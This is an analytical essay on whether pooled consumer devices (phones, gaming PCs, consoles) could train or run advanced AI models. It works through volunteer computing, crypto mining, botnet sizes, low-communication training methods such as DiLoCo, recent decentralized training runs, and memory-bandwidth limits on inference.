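### Bitcoin

Bitcoin miners stopped using consumer hardware completely. In 2009 they used ordinary processors, and from 2010 graphics cards. Chips built only to mine Bitcoin appeared in 2013, and within a year or two a graphics card could no longer earn enough to cover its electricity. Ethereum miners had mostly avoided this because Ethereum mining needed a lot of memory, which costs about the same in a specialized machine as on a gaming card.

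A good gaming card might make 5 billion Bitcoin guesses per second. For the 250 million PCs with a graphics card:

250 million × 5 billion ≈ 1.25 × 10^18 guesses per second

The Bitcoin network was computing 943 × 10^18 hashes per second when Epoch AI checked, so all the world's gaming PCs would have added about 0.1 percent. Epoch AI values the network's infrastructure at $30 billion and uses it as an optimistic example of how large a decentralized network can become. The example is a fair measure of how much money such a network can attract, but it is not evidence that consumer devices would supply the hardware. The share of consumer computing power harvested for Bitcoin today is practically zero.

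### Hijacked devices

Criminals also pool devices without asking the owners. Dutch authorities said in 2010 that a network called Bredolab had taken over at least 30 million computers. In 2024 the US Department of Justice linked another network, 911 S5, to more than 19 million internet addresses, and the FBI's director said it was likely the largest such network ever. Google said in 2025 that a third, BadBox 2.0, included more than 10 million devices.

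None of these numbers is a count of computers available at one time. A home's internet address can change, so one PC may account for several of the 19 million addresses, and the Dutch figure covers more than a year of infections. 911 S5 had at most 1.4 percent of the world's 1.4 billion Windows PCs.

The type of device matters more. BadBox 2.0 consisted largely of cheap TV boxes and similar gadgets. Another network, which the US and allied governments put at 260,000 devices in 2024, was made up of routers, cameras, network storage devices and similar equipment. A router needs only enough processing power to pass on data, and a camera only enough to compress video. Neither has a graphics card like a gaming PC's, and most have little memory. Criminals value such networks mainly for their internet connections, so even millions of devices may provide very little computing power.

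### Networks that pay owners today

Several companies now pay people for the use of their devices, but the size of most of their networks can't be checked. Salad, which rents out gaming PCs, has advertised about 60,000 graphics cards active per day. If that is right, it has about 0.02 percent of the cards in private PCs. Acurast, which pays phone owners in its own cryptocurrency, reported around 150,000 phones in late 2025, or about 0.003 percent of the 5 billion in use. Its count is easier to check because it registers the phones on a public blockchain.

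Device counts from networks that pay per device may be inflated, because the payments give people a reason to register fake devices and the network benefits from a high count. In April 2024, io.net, a network that includes data-center chips as well as consumer devices, found that someone had been registering fake graphics cards to collect rewards. After it tightened its checks, the number of connected cards reportedly dropped from about 600,000 to 10,000.

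### Altruism, payment and compulsion

The fractions below are shares of the fleet's peak unless the table says otherwise.

| Case | Motive | Size | Harvested fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home, 2006 | altruism | 332,000 computers | 0.002% |
| Folding@home on PlayStation 3, 2007 to 2012 | altruism | about 2,000 consoles at a time | 0.006% of PlayStation 3s |
| All volunteer projects, 2018 | mostly altruism | 700,000 devices | 0.01% |
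| Folding@home, April 2020 | altruism in a crisis | over 1 million devices | 0.04% |
| Ethereum, single-card PCs, 2022 | payment | 0.6 million cards | 0.2% |
| Ethereum, all cards, 2022 | payment | 20 million cards | 7% |
| Salad, recent claim | payment | 60,000 cards | 0.02% of graphics cards |
| 911 S5, until 2022 | compulsion | up to 19 million PCs | at most 1.4% of Windows PCs; computing unknown |

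The Ethereum rows are somewhat high compared with the Folding@home and SETI@home rows, because they count the full rated speed of every card rather than work actually done. At a third of rated speed, single-card mining PCs would come to less than 0.1 percent.

Altruism seems to get many people to try donating computing power, but far fewer to keep doing it. The PlayStation 3 program had a willing manufacturer and millions of users, yet ended up with only a few thousand consoles at a time. The pandemic gave people a much better reason to help, but the extra help lasted only months. Volunteer computing costs projects much less than renting from the cloud because volunteers buy the hardware and pay for the electricity. Anderson calculates that one petaFLOP/s would cost $42 million a year on Amazon's cloud but only about $100,000 from volunteers.

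Payment mostly changes how much each participant contributes. Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency that rewards people for BOINC work, had 3,019 active users in December 2018, according to *Powershare Mechanics*, and they supplied over 25 percent of BOINC's computing power. They made up less than 2 percent of BOINC's volunteers, who numbered about 175,000 that year, and on average each contributed roughly 19 times as much as an unpaid volunteer. Some of them surely had a lot of hardware already and joined Gridcoin to be paid for it. Others presumably bought more, as the Ethereum miners did.

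AI work probably couldn't pay as well as mining did. An H100 has about 33 times the 16-bit speed of an RTX 4060, so if an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the gaming card's work is worth at most 8 cents an hour, or $1.80 a day. A PC drawing 250 watts uses about $1 of electricity a day. That leaves the owner 80 cents a day, before the network's cut and any discount for a slow connection or the risk that the owner switches the PC off. Ethereum mining paid several times that in May 2021, and even then only a small minority of gaming PCs seem to have joined.

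## What share would be needed to train an advanced model

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26. One formula turns such a total into a number of devices:

devices needed = training compute × penalty ÷ (seconds × peak per device × availability × sustained share)

The penalty is the amount of arithmetic scattered machines need to train a model, divided by the amount a data center needs to train an equally good one. The first results here are for a penalty of 1, the most favorable case.

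To finish a training run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the devices together must sustain 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a model like GPT-4 and 5.8 × 10^19 for one like Grok 4. In round numbers, a phone averages 0.1 trillion FLOP/s if it has a peak of 1.5 trillion, is available a third of the time and sustains 20 percent of its peak while available. At that rate, GPT-4 would take 23 million phones and Grok 4 about 580 million. A graphics card with a peak of 50 trillion FLOP/s that is available a third of the time and sustains 30 percent of its peak averages 5 trillion, so GPT-4 would take about half a million cards and Grok 4 about 12 million.

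The central estimates for the devices people actually own are less generous:

| Device | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Availability × sustained share | GPT-4 class | Grok 4 class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average phone | 1.0 | 0.20 × 0.15 | 77 million (1.5% of phones) | 1.9 billion (39%) |
| Recent flagship phone | 2.5 | 0.20 × 0.15 | 31 million (2.6% of flagships) | 770 million (64%) |
| Graphics card with AI circuits | 40 | 0.25 × 0.30 | 0.8 million (0.5% of such cards) | 19 million (13%) |

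One good graphics card does the work of 100 average phones, so a serious attempt would start with gaming PCs.

As harvested fractions of the fleet's 16-bit peak of 16.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the two runs come to:

2.3 × 10^18 ÷ 16.2 × 10^21 ≈ 0.014 percent for GPT-4

5.8 × 10^19 ÷ 16.2 × 10^21 ≈ 0.36 percent for Grok 4

Across the low and high estimates of the fleet, training GPT-4 would take 0.006 to 0.035 percent of it, and training Grok 4 would take 0.16 to 0.86 percent. Folding@home obtained about 0.04 percent in April 2020, so a volunteer project that popular could in principle train GPT-4 today. Grok 4 would take nine times Folding@home's share.

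Grok 4 is also no longer a good stand-in for the largest models. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has recently grown fivefold per year. If that continued, a frontier run in late 2026 would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.9 percent of the fleet's peak. Only about 5 percent of that peak is usable, even if every owner takes part.

In training, all the machines adjust the same set of numbers and have to keep their copies synchronized. The calculation so far leaves this out and treats training like SETI@home, where each computer works alone for hours and then sends in a small result.

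### Sending the updates

In the usual method, data parallelism, every node has a full copy of the model and works on its own part of the training text. After each batch, each node has calculated one correction per parameter, called a gradient. The nodes average their gradients, apply the same update and go on to the next batch.

Epoch AI calculates what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, if each node had a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

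14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000 updates

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of 2 accounts for the data travelling out and back. Adding nodes wouldn't help, because each one would still have to send a number for every parameter. Nobody would train a model this way over the internet, but the calculation shows how much the other methods have to reduce data transfer.

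The biggest saving comes from synchronizing less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, every node starts from the same model and trains it on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. Each node then sends only the change in its parameters. The nodes average these changes, apply the average to the shared model together with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the result. In experiments, nodes trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which alone reduces 5,000 years to 10.

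Compression reduces the size of each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Every node keeps the changes it didn't send and adds them to its next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. The run exchanged these compressed updates every 30 steps. Together, the compression and the infrequent exchanges cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400. For the 671-billion-parameter model, that would reduce 5,000 years to a little over one. Exchanging every 500 steps would reduce it to less than a month, but nobody seems to have shown that exchanges this rare work with such heavy compression on a model of that size.

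*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with similar results for well-equipped nodes. Ordinary data parallelism needs a 324-gigabit-per-second connection to keep the chips busy half the time on the same 671-billion-parameter model. Synchronizing every 300 steps reduces this to 1.7 gigabits per second before any compression, which is still 28 times a typical home upload speed.

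Covenant-72B's exchanges would also require larger downloads with more participants, because every peer (a participant with its own copy of the model) downloads the updates of all the others. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, so with 20 peers each has to download 19 × 2 = 38 gigabytes per round. At the 500 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues give as the limit, this takes ten minutes, yet they report an average of 70 seconds. The figures fit if the limit applied separately to each of a peer's eight graphics processors, for a total of 4 gigabits per second, which few homes have. With 1,000 peers, each would have to download 2 terabytes per round, so a large consumer project would need central servers to do the averaging.

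### Splitting a model that doesn't fit

DiLoCo requires every node to hold the whole model. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine stores the gradients and some running averages as well as the parameters themselves. For 671 billion parameters:

671 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 10.7 terabytes

A phone app can typically use only 512 megabytes of memory, according to Xue and colleagues' paper on idle computing. Holding one copy of the model would take 21,000 such phones, or about 1,300 graphics cards with 8 gigabytes each, like the RTX 4060. The limit is probably higher on recent flagship phones, but a phone with ten times as much memory could still hold only a small fraction of the model.

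The 16 bytes also leave out activations, the intermediate results that a machine has to store until it calculates the gradients. In Xue and colleagues' example, a 13-billion-parameter model with 128 texts per batch needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, of which activations take 1.4. Using smaller batches or recalculating activations when needed would save much of this memory but make training somewhat slower.

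Several nodes can share one copy of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few of the model's layers, passes its output to the node with the next layers, and later receives gradients back the same way. The data passed between nodes grows in proportion to the model's width, while the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. Nodes training a large model therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network, which is one of the few ways size helps here. The company Pluralis Research also compresses the data sent between layers to about a hundredth of its original size.

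Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can be split in another way. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a method that lowers the memory each node needs, and reports using it to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate NVIDIA L40S cards over the internet. Each card has 48 gigabytes of memory, six times as much as an RTX 4060.

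Xue and colleagues go furthest and split individual multiplications across devices. Each device receives some rows of one table of numbers and some columns of another, multiplies them and returns the results. The inputs are larger than the results, which suits home connections because they usually download much faster than they upload. But a central server has to hand out the work and collect the results for every layer of the model.

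### The penalty for many copies

Training many copies of a model separately and averaging them only occasionally makes the model somewhat worse. Charles and colleagues measured this with 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies of models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates from their results that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold reduction in training compute.

The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data allows a check. In it, the model's prediction error is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies. Eight copies raise the error by 2.4 percent. A larger model can make up for that, and since larger models also get proportionally more training text, the compute grows with the square of the size:

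8^0.0116 ≈ 1.0244

1.0244^(1 ÷ 0.0985) ≈ 1.28 times as many parameters

1.28^2 ≈ 1.6 times as much compute

That is close to Epoch's 1.5. Epoch extends the pattern "naively" to 10,000 nodes by assuming that every further eightfold increase multiplies the penalty by another 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the penalty would be 1.5^4.4, or about 6. The fitted formula would give 9, and the gap measured on the 2.4-billion-parameter model, which is smaller than the formula suggests, would give 4. All three figures extrapolate from data on eight copies to more than a thousand times as many, so the true penalty could easily lie outside the range of 4 to 9.

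The penalty is smaller in large models, but it was still present at 10 billion parameters. With 35 million parameters, eight copies had a 3.9 percent higher error than ordinary training, and with 2.4 billion only 1.1 percent. Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of copies. By those curves, four copies should match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters and beat it beyond that. But when they trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, four copies were still 0.18 and 0.29 percent worse. They hadn't tuned these larger runs as thoroughly, which may explain the shortfall. The gap is small, but it didn't narrow between those two sizes.

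The penalty depends on the number of copies, not of devices. If 21,000 phones hold one copy, 77 million phones make about 3,700 copies, and 770,000 graphics cards make about 600. Epoch's pattern gives penalties of about 5 and 3.5 for those numbers, so 6 is a slightly cautious working figure. It changes the results a lot:

| Training run | FLOP | Harvested fraction, no penalty | With a sixfold penalty |
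|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 class | 2 × 10^25 | 0.014% | 0.09% |
| Grok 4 class | 5 × 10^26 | 0.36% | 2.1% |
| Frontier in late 2026 (extrapolated) | 4 × 10^27 | 2.9% | 17% |

With the penalty, training a GPT-4-class model would take about twice Folding@home's highest share, or 4.6 million graphics cards. Training Grok 4 would take more than 50 times Folding@home's highest share. That would be 116 million graphics cards, three quarters of all those with AI circuits, or 12 billion phones, more than twice as many as exist. Training a frontier model in late 2026 would take more than three times the computing power the whole fleet could supply.

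### What has been trained so far

The models that developers have trained over the internet are much smaller, and the larger ones used data-center chips. The FLOP figures again assume six operations per parameter and token:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s in 14 nodes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 17 peers at a time, each with at least 8 B200s |
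| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo, with nodes exchanging 8-bit updates every 100 steps. Only approved participants could join. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8 minutes synchronizing.

Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, but in practice participants needed eight B200s, which together cost around $300,000 at Epoch's estimated price. They needed that many because 72 billion parameters at 16 bytes each take up 1.15 terabytes of memory. A program called Gauntlet selected which updates to use by testing on small samples of text whether they improved the model, and participants earned cryptocurrency for their work. Gauntlet also compared how much an update improved the model on the participant's assigned text and on other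 text, which helped to catch people who copied someone else's update. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

The resulting model, Covenant-72B, performs respectably for its size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Lidin and colleagues report a score of 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, and Consilience 40B, which Nous Research trained over the internet, scored 24.2, about the same as guessing. Distributed training can therefore produce a good model, at least with 20 well-connected groups of data-center chips, but Covenant-72B used only a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute.

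Pluralis-8B is the best evidence about consumer hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis divided the model into seven stages, with each contributor's machine holding only one. Separate programs send each piece of training text through one machine per stage, favoring faster machines and avoiding any that have dropped out of the network. Machines holding the same stage average a small part of their parameters from time to time in the background, so no machine has to stop and wait.

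The run lasted 40 days and processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP of pooled peak capacity. Two divisions show how hard the hardware worked:

170,000 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 40,000 trillion FLOP/s of pooled peak capacity

(170,000 × 6 × 8.6 billion) ÷ (40,000 trillion) ≈ 22 percent

That efficiency is somewhat below the 30 percent assumed here for graphics cards, but far above the 2 percent in Xue and colleagues' small test. It is also 63 percent of the efficiency of H100s in a data center, which is surprisingly good for machines connected over the internet.

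These weren't typical gaming PCs, though. If all 330 nodes had run from start to finish, they would have averaged about 120 trillion FLOP/s each, three times the central estimate for a card with AI circuits. Many left early, so either the average was even higher or Pluralis's own machines, which also took part, supplied much of the capacity. Contributors also needed a connection of 200 megabits per second, more than three times a typical home upload speed. Pluralis's machines did the averaging within each stage, so the run depended on a central operator more than "permissionless" suggests.

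Machines joined the Pluralis run 669 times and left 607 times, or about 15 departures a day. Meta's largest Llama 3 run used 16,384 H100s and had about 8 unexpected interruptions a day. Per machine, Pluralis lost contributors roughly a hundred times as often. At that rate, a run with a million cards would lose one every two seconds. Avraham and colleagues used smaller runs to test how much disruption training can tolerate. Training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others, but the model got worse when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging.

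The pooled sustained speed was about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Training a GPT-4-class model in 100 days would require 260 times that speed with no penalty, or about 1,600 times with a sixfold penalty.

Universities have tried a less ambitious version with their own hardware. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, trained GPT-2 Medium and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model across several campuses. They report that firewalls block incoming connections, drivers and software versions don't match, and older cards lack number formats that newer ones use. Mixing formats can corrupt the combined gradients without any error message. They solved the firewall problem by having every site connect outward to a cloud server. They consider the problems unsolved at the scale that widely shared training would require.

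### The case for phones

Shen and colleagues' figure of 60,723 phones for DeepSeek-V3 compares only peak speeds, and at 16-bit precision it already rises to about 900,000. The training formula adds the other missing factors. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An iPhone 16 Pro with 20 percent availability and a 15 percent sustained share delivers 0.068 trillion FLOP/s, and so:

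3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (60,723 × 0.068 trillion) ≈ 8 × 10^8 seconds, or 25 years

With no penalty, training the model in 100 days would take 5.6 million iPhone 16 Pros. Shen and colleagues write that the phones would "ideally" work in parallel. Besides the phones' computing power, they want to use the private data on them, because they expect public text to run out.

Xue and colleagues tested phones only on tiny models. A model with 1.3 billion parameters needs 15 phones or 4 laptops to hold it. In their paper on decentralized and sustainable training, they estimate that the 15 phones would use 98 watt-hours for a job that takes a graphics card 152. That is almost exactly ten times what a single phone used on a model a tenth of the size. The estimate therefore includes almost no energy for the time phones spend waiting for each other or for the network, which is the main difficulty of distributed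 training.

Their paper on idle computing makes much bigger claims, all from simulations. In one table, 256 devices take 37 seconds to train a 13-billion-parameter model on one batch, about as long as an A100 (the H100's predecessor), and 512 devices take 16.6 seconds on a similar model. A later table gives 1,037 seconds for that second model at the same batch size, about 60 times as long, even though it uses 1,024 devices.

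The 16.6-second figure seems too low because its worked example covers only a small fraction of the multiplication. It gives each of the 512 devices 10 rows and 10 columns, so each computes 100 results and together they compute 51,200 of the 671 million needed. To compute them all, each device would have to download about 23 megabytes instead of 0.2, several times in each of the model's 40 layers. The 1,037-second figure is probably closer to reality. At that speed, 1,024 phones and laptops do about a thirtieth of the work of one A100.

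Even if the faster figures were right, the servers would be a problem. Xue and colleagues estimate that a server with a 200-gigabit connection can coordinate 1,000 to 2,000 devices at once, and price it at $4.46 an hour before network charges. With 77 million phones, of which a fifth are online at any time, a GPT-4-class run would need 7,700 to 15,400 such servers for 2,400 hours:

7,700 × 2,400 × $4.46 ≈ $82 million

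15,400 × 2,400 × $4.46 ≈ $165 million

Renting H100s for the entire training run would cost about $35 million, assuming a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour and 40 percent of peak performance. The project would lose money even if the phones were free.

### Whether pooled training can catch up

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered frontier training on scattered hardware infeasible. By December 2025, Epoch AI thought training on scattered hardware was probably technically feasible but unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because the people involved would not be able to gather enough of it.

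Epoch's technical optimism comes from how little INTELLECT-1 did to save bandwidth. Sending 4-bit instead of 8-bit updates, and only a quarter of the values, would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Since larger models also get more training text, that means about 64 times the compute. Training and synchronizing at the same time could double the size again, for another factor of 4:

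6 × 10^22 × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly the compute used to train GPT-4, and the methods needed already exist separately. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues finished a few months later, supports the first part of the argument. But the calculation is based on connections between data-center nodes rather than home connections.

The compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. The largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so at those rates catching up would take at least five years.

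Epoch doubts that the 20-fold growth can last that long. From Folding@home's peak and the money invested in Bitcoin mining, it estimates that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, which it says allows 3 to 6 more years of growth at the current rate. That looks too long, which strengthens Epoch's doubt, because at 20-fold per year a factor of 50 takes only 1.3 years and a factor of 5,000 only 2.8. Frontier runs would also keep growing in that time, and decentralized runs would still be 20 to 160 times smaller when they reached their limit.

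Today's networks may also be further behind than Epoch thought. It credits the largest of them, Covenant AI's Templar, with 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. That would be more than the 8-bit peak of 160 B200s, the minimum hardware of 20 peers. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B, which Templar trained, imply a much lower speed. An average of 16.9 peers processed about 200 million tokens per round, and a round took 1,270 seconds:

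6 × 72 billion × 200 million ÷ 1,270 s ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

If that is right, a frontier data center has more than 4,000 times the network's computing power, and the network would need nine years to train a GPT-4-class model.

None of this rules out smaller models. Four or five million good graphics cards could train a GPT-4-class model in 100 days even with a sixfold penalty, and Ethereum miners once ran about 20 million cards. But mining machines barely needed to communicate with each other, and a training network that paid as well as mining would probably also attract dedicated hardware, as Covenant-72B did from the start. The difference between gaming PCs and small clusters may not matter much to regulators, because rules enforced only through large data centers would miss models trained on either, as Epoch AI points out.

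## What share would be needed to run advanced models

Running a finished model is much easier to divide among devices than training one. Machines that train a model together have to keep synchronizing, even with methods like DiLoCo. A finished model doesn't change, so a device that holds a complete copy can answer a question without contacting any other device. If its owner switches it off, another device can answer instead.

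Operations per second are a poor guide to how fast it answers, though. Two other limits usually matter more, and both come from memory.

### Size and bandwidth

The first limit is that the model's weights (its stored parameters) have to fit in the device's memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Several companies offer open models of about this size. Mistral AI's Mistral 3 family, for example, includes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token.

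The second limit is memory bandwidth. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all the weights it uses. For a single user, this gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The memory of an iPhone 16 Pro transfers 8 bytes at a time, 7.5 billion times per second, or 60 GB per second. With the 4 GB model, the phone can therefore generate at most 60 ÷ 4 = 15 tokens per second. An RTX 4060 reads 272 GB per second, so it can generate at most 68 tokens per second.

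The phone's processors could generate text much faster if data reached them more quickly. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion for this 8-billion-parameter model, so the GPU could do the arithmetic for 141 tokens per second and the NPU, at its advertised 8-bit speed, for almost 2,200. When generating text, the NPU would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time, waiting for data.

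| Device | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Bandwidth ceiling, tokens/s | 16-bit arithmetic ceiling, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro (GPU) | 60 | 15 | 141 |
| RTX 4060 | 272 | 68 | 1,900 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 448 | 13,000 |
| H100 | 3,350 | 838 | 62,000 |

For one user, an H100 is 56 times as fast as the phone, not 440 times as in 16-bit arithmetic.

Real speeds are lower than the ceiling, sometimes far lower. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, an open model that uses only 3 of its 35 billion parameters for each token, generates a little over 200 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, about a fifth of its ceiling. Speculative decoding gets around the ceiling by having a much smaller model predict the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in one read of its weights. This can double the speed or more when the predictions are accurate.

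Arithmetic speed still matters for processing the prompt, because the model handles all the prompt's tokens together and one read of the weights serves thousands of them. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 1.3 × 10^14 operations. At peak speed, this would take the phone's GPU nearly a minute, its NPU or an RTX 4060 about 4 seconds, and an H100 0.13 seconds.

Fifteen tokens per second is faster than most people read, but it is slow for reasoning models, which generate long reasoning text before they answer. Epoch AI puts the average output of current reasoning models at up to 20,000 tokens. An output of that length would take the phone 22 minutes and the RTX 4060 about 5.

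Long outputs also need more memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model, 2 GiB for the software and 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation. (A GiB is about 7 percent more than a GB.) On these assumptions, an RTX 5090 with 32 GB can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. For a 20,000-token conversation, the cache grows to 15 GiB, which reduces the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

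An 8-billion-parameter model has a smaller cache, typically around half a GiB for 8,000 tokens, so the model fits on an 8 GB graphics card. It only just fits on a phone with 8 GB, because the operating system and other apps also use memory, and it doesn't fit on most phones in use.

### A small model on idle devices

The number of tokens the idle fleet could generate depends on how many devices can hold the model. There doesn't seem to be a count of phones by memory size, so the central case assumes that 900 million phones and tablets have enough memory, mostly flagships from the last few years. It also assumes that half of the PCs without a graphics card and 80 percent of the graphics cards with AI circuits can hold the model. The table multiplies millions of devices by their availability and by the tokens per second each sustains. Phones are assumed to sustain half the speed their bandwidth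 allows, because of heat, and other devices about 70 percent.

| Class | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | 400 × 0.10 × 4 | 900 × 0.20 × 6 | 1,600 × 0.33 × 12 |
| PCs without a graphics card | 200 × 0.08 × 5 | 300 × 0.15 × 9 | 500 × 0.60 × 15 |
| PCs with a graphics card | 80 × 0.08 × 45 | 120 × 0.25 × 70 | 200 × 0.60 × 100 |
| PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series | 107 × 0.05 × 50 | 121 × 0.15 × 70 | 133 × 0.33 × 90 |
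| **Total, billion tokens/s** | **0.8** | **4.9** | **27** |

In the central case, about 270 million copies of the model would run at any moment and together generate 4.9 billion tokens per second. Parked cars would add little because so few have a fast computer.

That is a lot of text. If a billion people each wanted 5,000 tokens a day, or nearly 4,000 words, the demand would average:

1 billion × 5,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 58 million tokens per second

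This would take 1.2 percent of the idle fleet's output, with a range of 0.2 to 7 percent.

A data center needs surprisingly few chips for the same job, because it serves many users with each read of the weights. Suppose an H100 holds the model in 8-bit, at 8 GB. One read takes 2.4 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for each user's next token takes only 0.008 milliseconds. The chip can therefore write a token for about 300 users in the time of one read before arithmetic becomes the limit:

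2.4 ÷ 0.008 = 300

In theory this comes to about 124,000 tokens per second. The chip must also read each user's cache, so the central assumption here is a fifth of that rate, or 25,000 tokens per second. At that rate, about 2,300 H100s could serve the billion people, and 200,000 could match the entire idle fleet. With 8,000-token conversations, only about 130 users' caches fit beside the weights, and the rate falls to roughly 6,000 tokens per second.

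The 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, if busy 80 percent of the time, could generate 320 billion tokens per second with this model. That is 65 times the central estimate for the idle fleet, or a little under 20 times if all the conversations are long. The consumer devices had about twice the theoretical 8-bit throughput of these chips, but they would generate fewer tokens, partly because of limited availability and mostly because each device reads its weights for a single user.

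Consumer devices could also serve several users each time they read the model's weights from memory. An RTX 4060 can do arithmetic fast enough for almost 30 users, but its memory would hold the caches of only two or three long conversations. If every graphics card and console in the table served ten users with no loss of speed, the fleet's total would rise to about 35 billion tokens per second, 11 percent of what the data centers could produce.

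A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures this kind of sharing directly by finding how many coding agents a system can serve at once per megawatt while keeping each reasonably fast. At the wattages assumed earlier for each class of device, the idle devices would generate about 350,000 tokens per second per megawatt with the small model. H100s would generate about 14 million with short conversations, or 3.4 million with long ones.

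### A large model in pieces

The strongest open models are far too big for one consumer device. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model, of which 52 billion are active for each token. The model is a mixture of experts, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that each step uses four of its 128 experts plus one that is always active.

At 4 bits per parameter, the two limits become:

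1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 525 GB to store

52 billion × 0.5 bytes = 26 GB to read per token

A mixture of experts reads only some of its weights for each token, but it must store all of them because any expert might be needed for the next token. Four B200s with about 180 GB each can hold the weights and leave room for caches. Consistent with this, Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral planned 8-bit and 4-bit versions for four to eight B200s or the newer B300s.

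One copy would need about 20 RTX 5090s, 88 graphics cards with 8 GB of memory, or 132 phones that each provide 4 GB. If a phone app can use only 512 MB, the limit that Xue and colleagues give, one copy would need more than a thousand phones.

The devices would form a chain, split by layers as in pipeline parallelism. The next token can't start until the current one has passed through every device and returned to the first. The message between two devices is small, roughly 20 kilobytes, and takes under 3 milliseconds to send at a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The delay of the connection itself matters more. If each hop takes 20 milliseconds, which is fairly good for two homes in the same region, the result for one user is:

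| Devices holding one copy | Reading weights, per token | Network delay, per token | Tokens/s for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B200s in one server | 3 ms | close to 0 | up to 300 |
| 20 RTX 5090s | 15 ms | 400 ms | 2.4 |
| 88 RTX 4060s | 96 ms | 1,760 ms | 0.5 |
| 132 phones | 433 ms | 2,640 ms | 0.3 |

At half a token per second, a 500-token answer takes about 17 minutes. Faster chips would hardly help, because the cards spend about 95 percent of the time waiting for the network. Speculative decoding would help more than it does on a single device, since a correct guess saves a trip around the whole chain. Splitting each multiplication among the devices would reduce the time spent reading the weights, but exchanging results within every layer would add even more delay.

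A chain also breaks when one of its cards leaves. If cards leave at about 5 percent per hour, as experience with volunteers' PCs suggests, a chain of 88 would lose one about every 14 minutes. The replacement would have to load its share of the weights and rebuild the part of each user's cache that the lost card held, unless the group kept spare copies.

A chain can work on many conversations at once, so its total output is better than the table suggests. The central case has 30 million suitable graphics cards available at any moment, enough for about 340,000 chains of 88. If each chain handles 200 conversations:

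200 ÷ 1.86 seconds per token ≈ 108 tokens per second per chain

340,000 × 108 ≈ 37 million tokens per second

A billion people using 5,000 tokens a day each would need 58 million tokens per second. With a model of this size, all the idle gaming PCs in the world could supply only about two thirds of that, and each user would wait almost two seconds per token. The figure of 200 conversations rests on an assumption about how much memory the cards have left for caches, so this result could easily be off by a factor of three.

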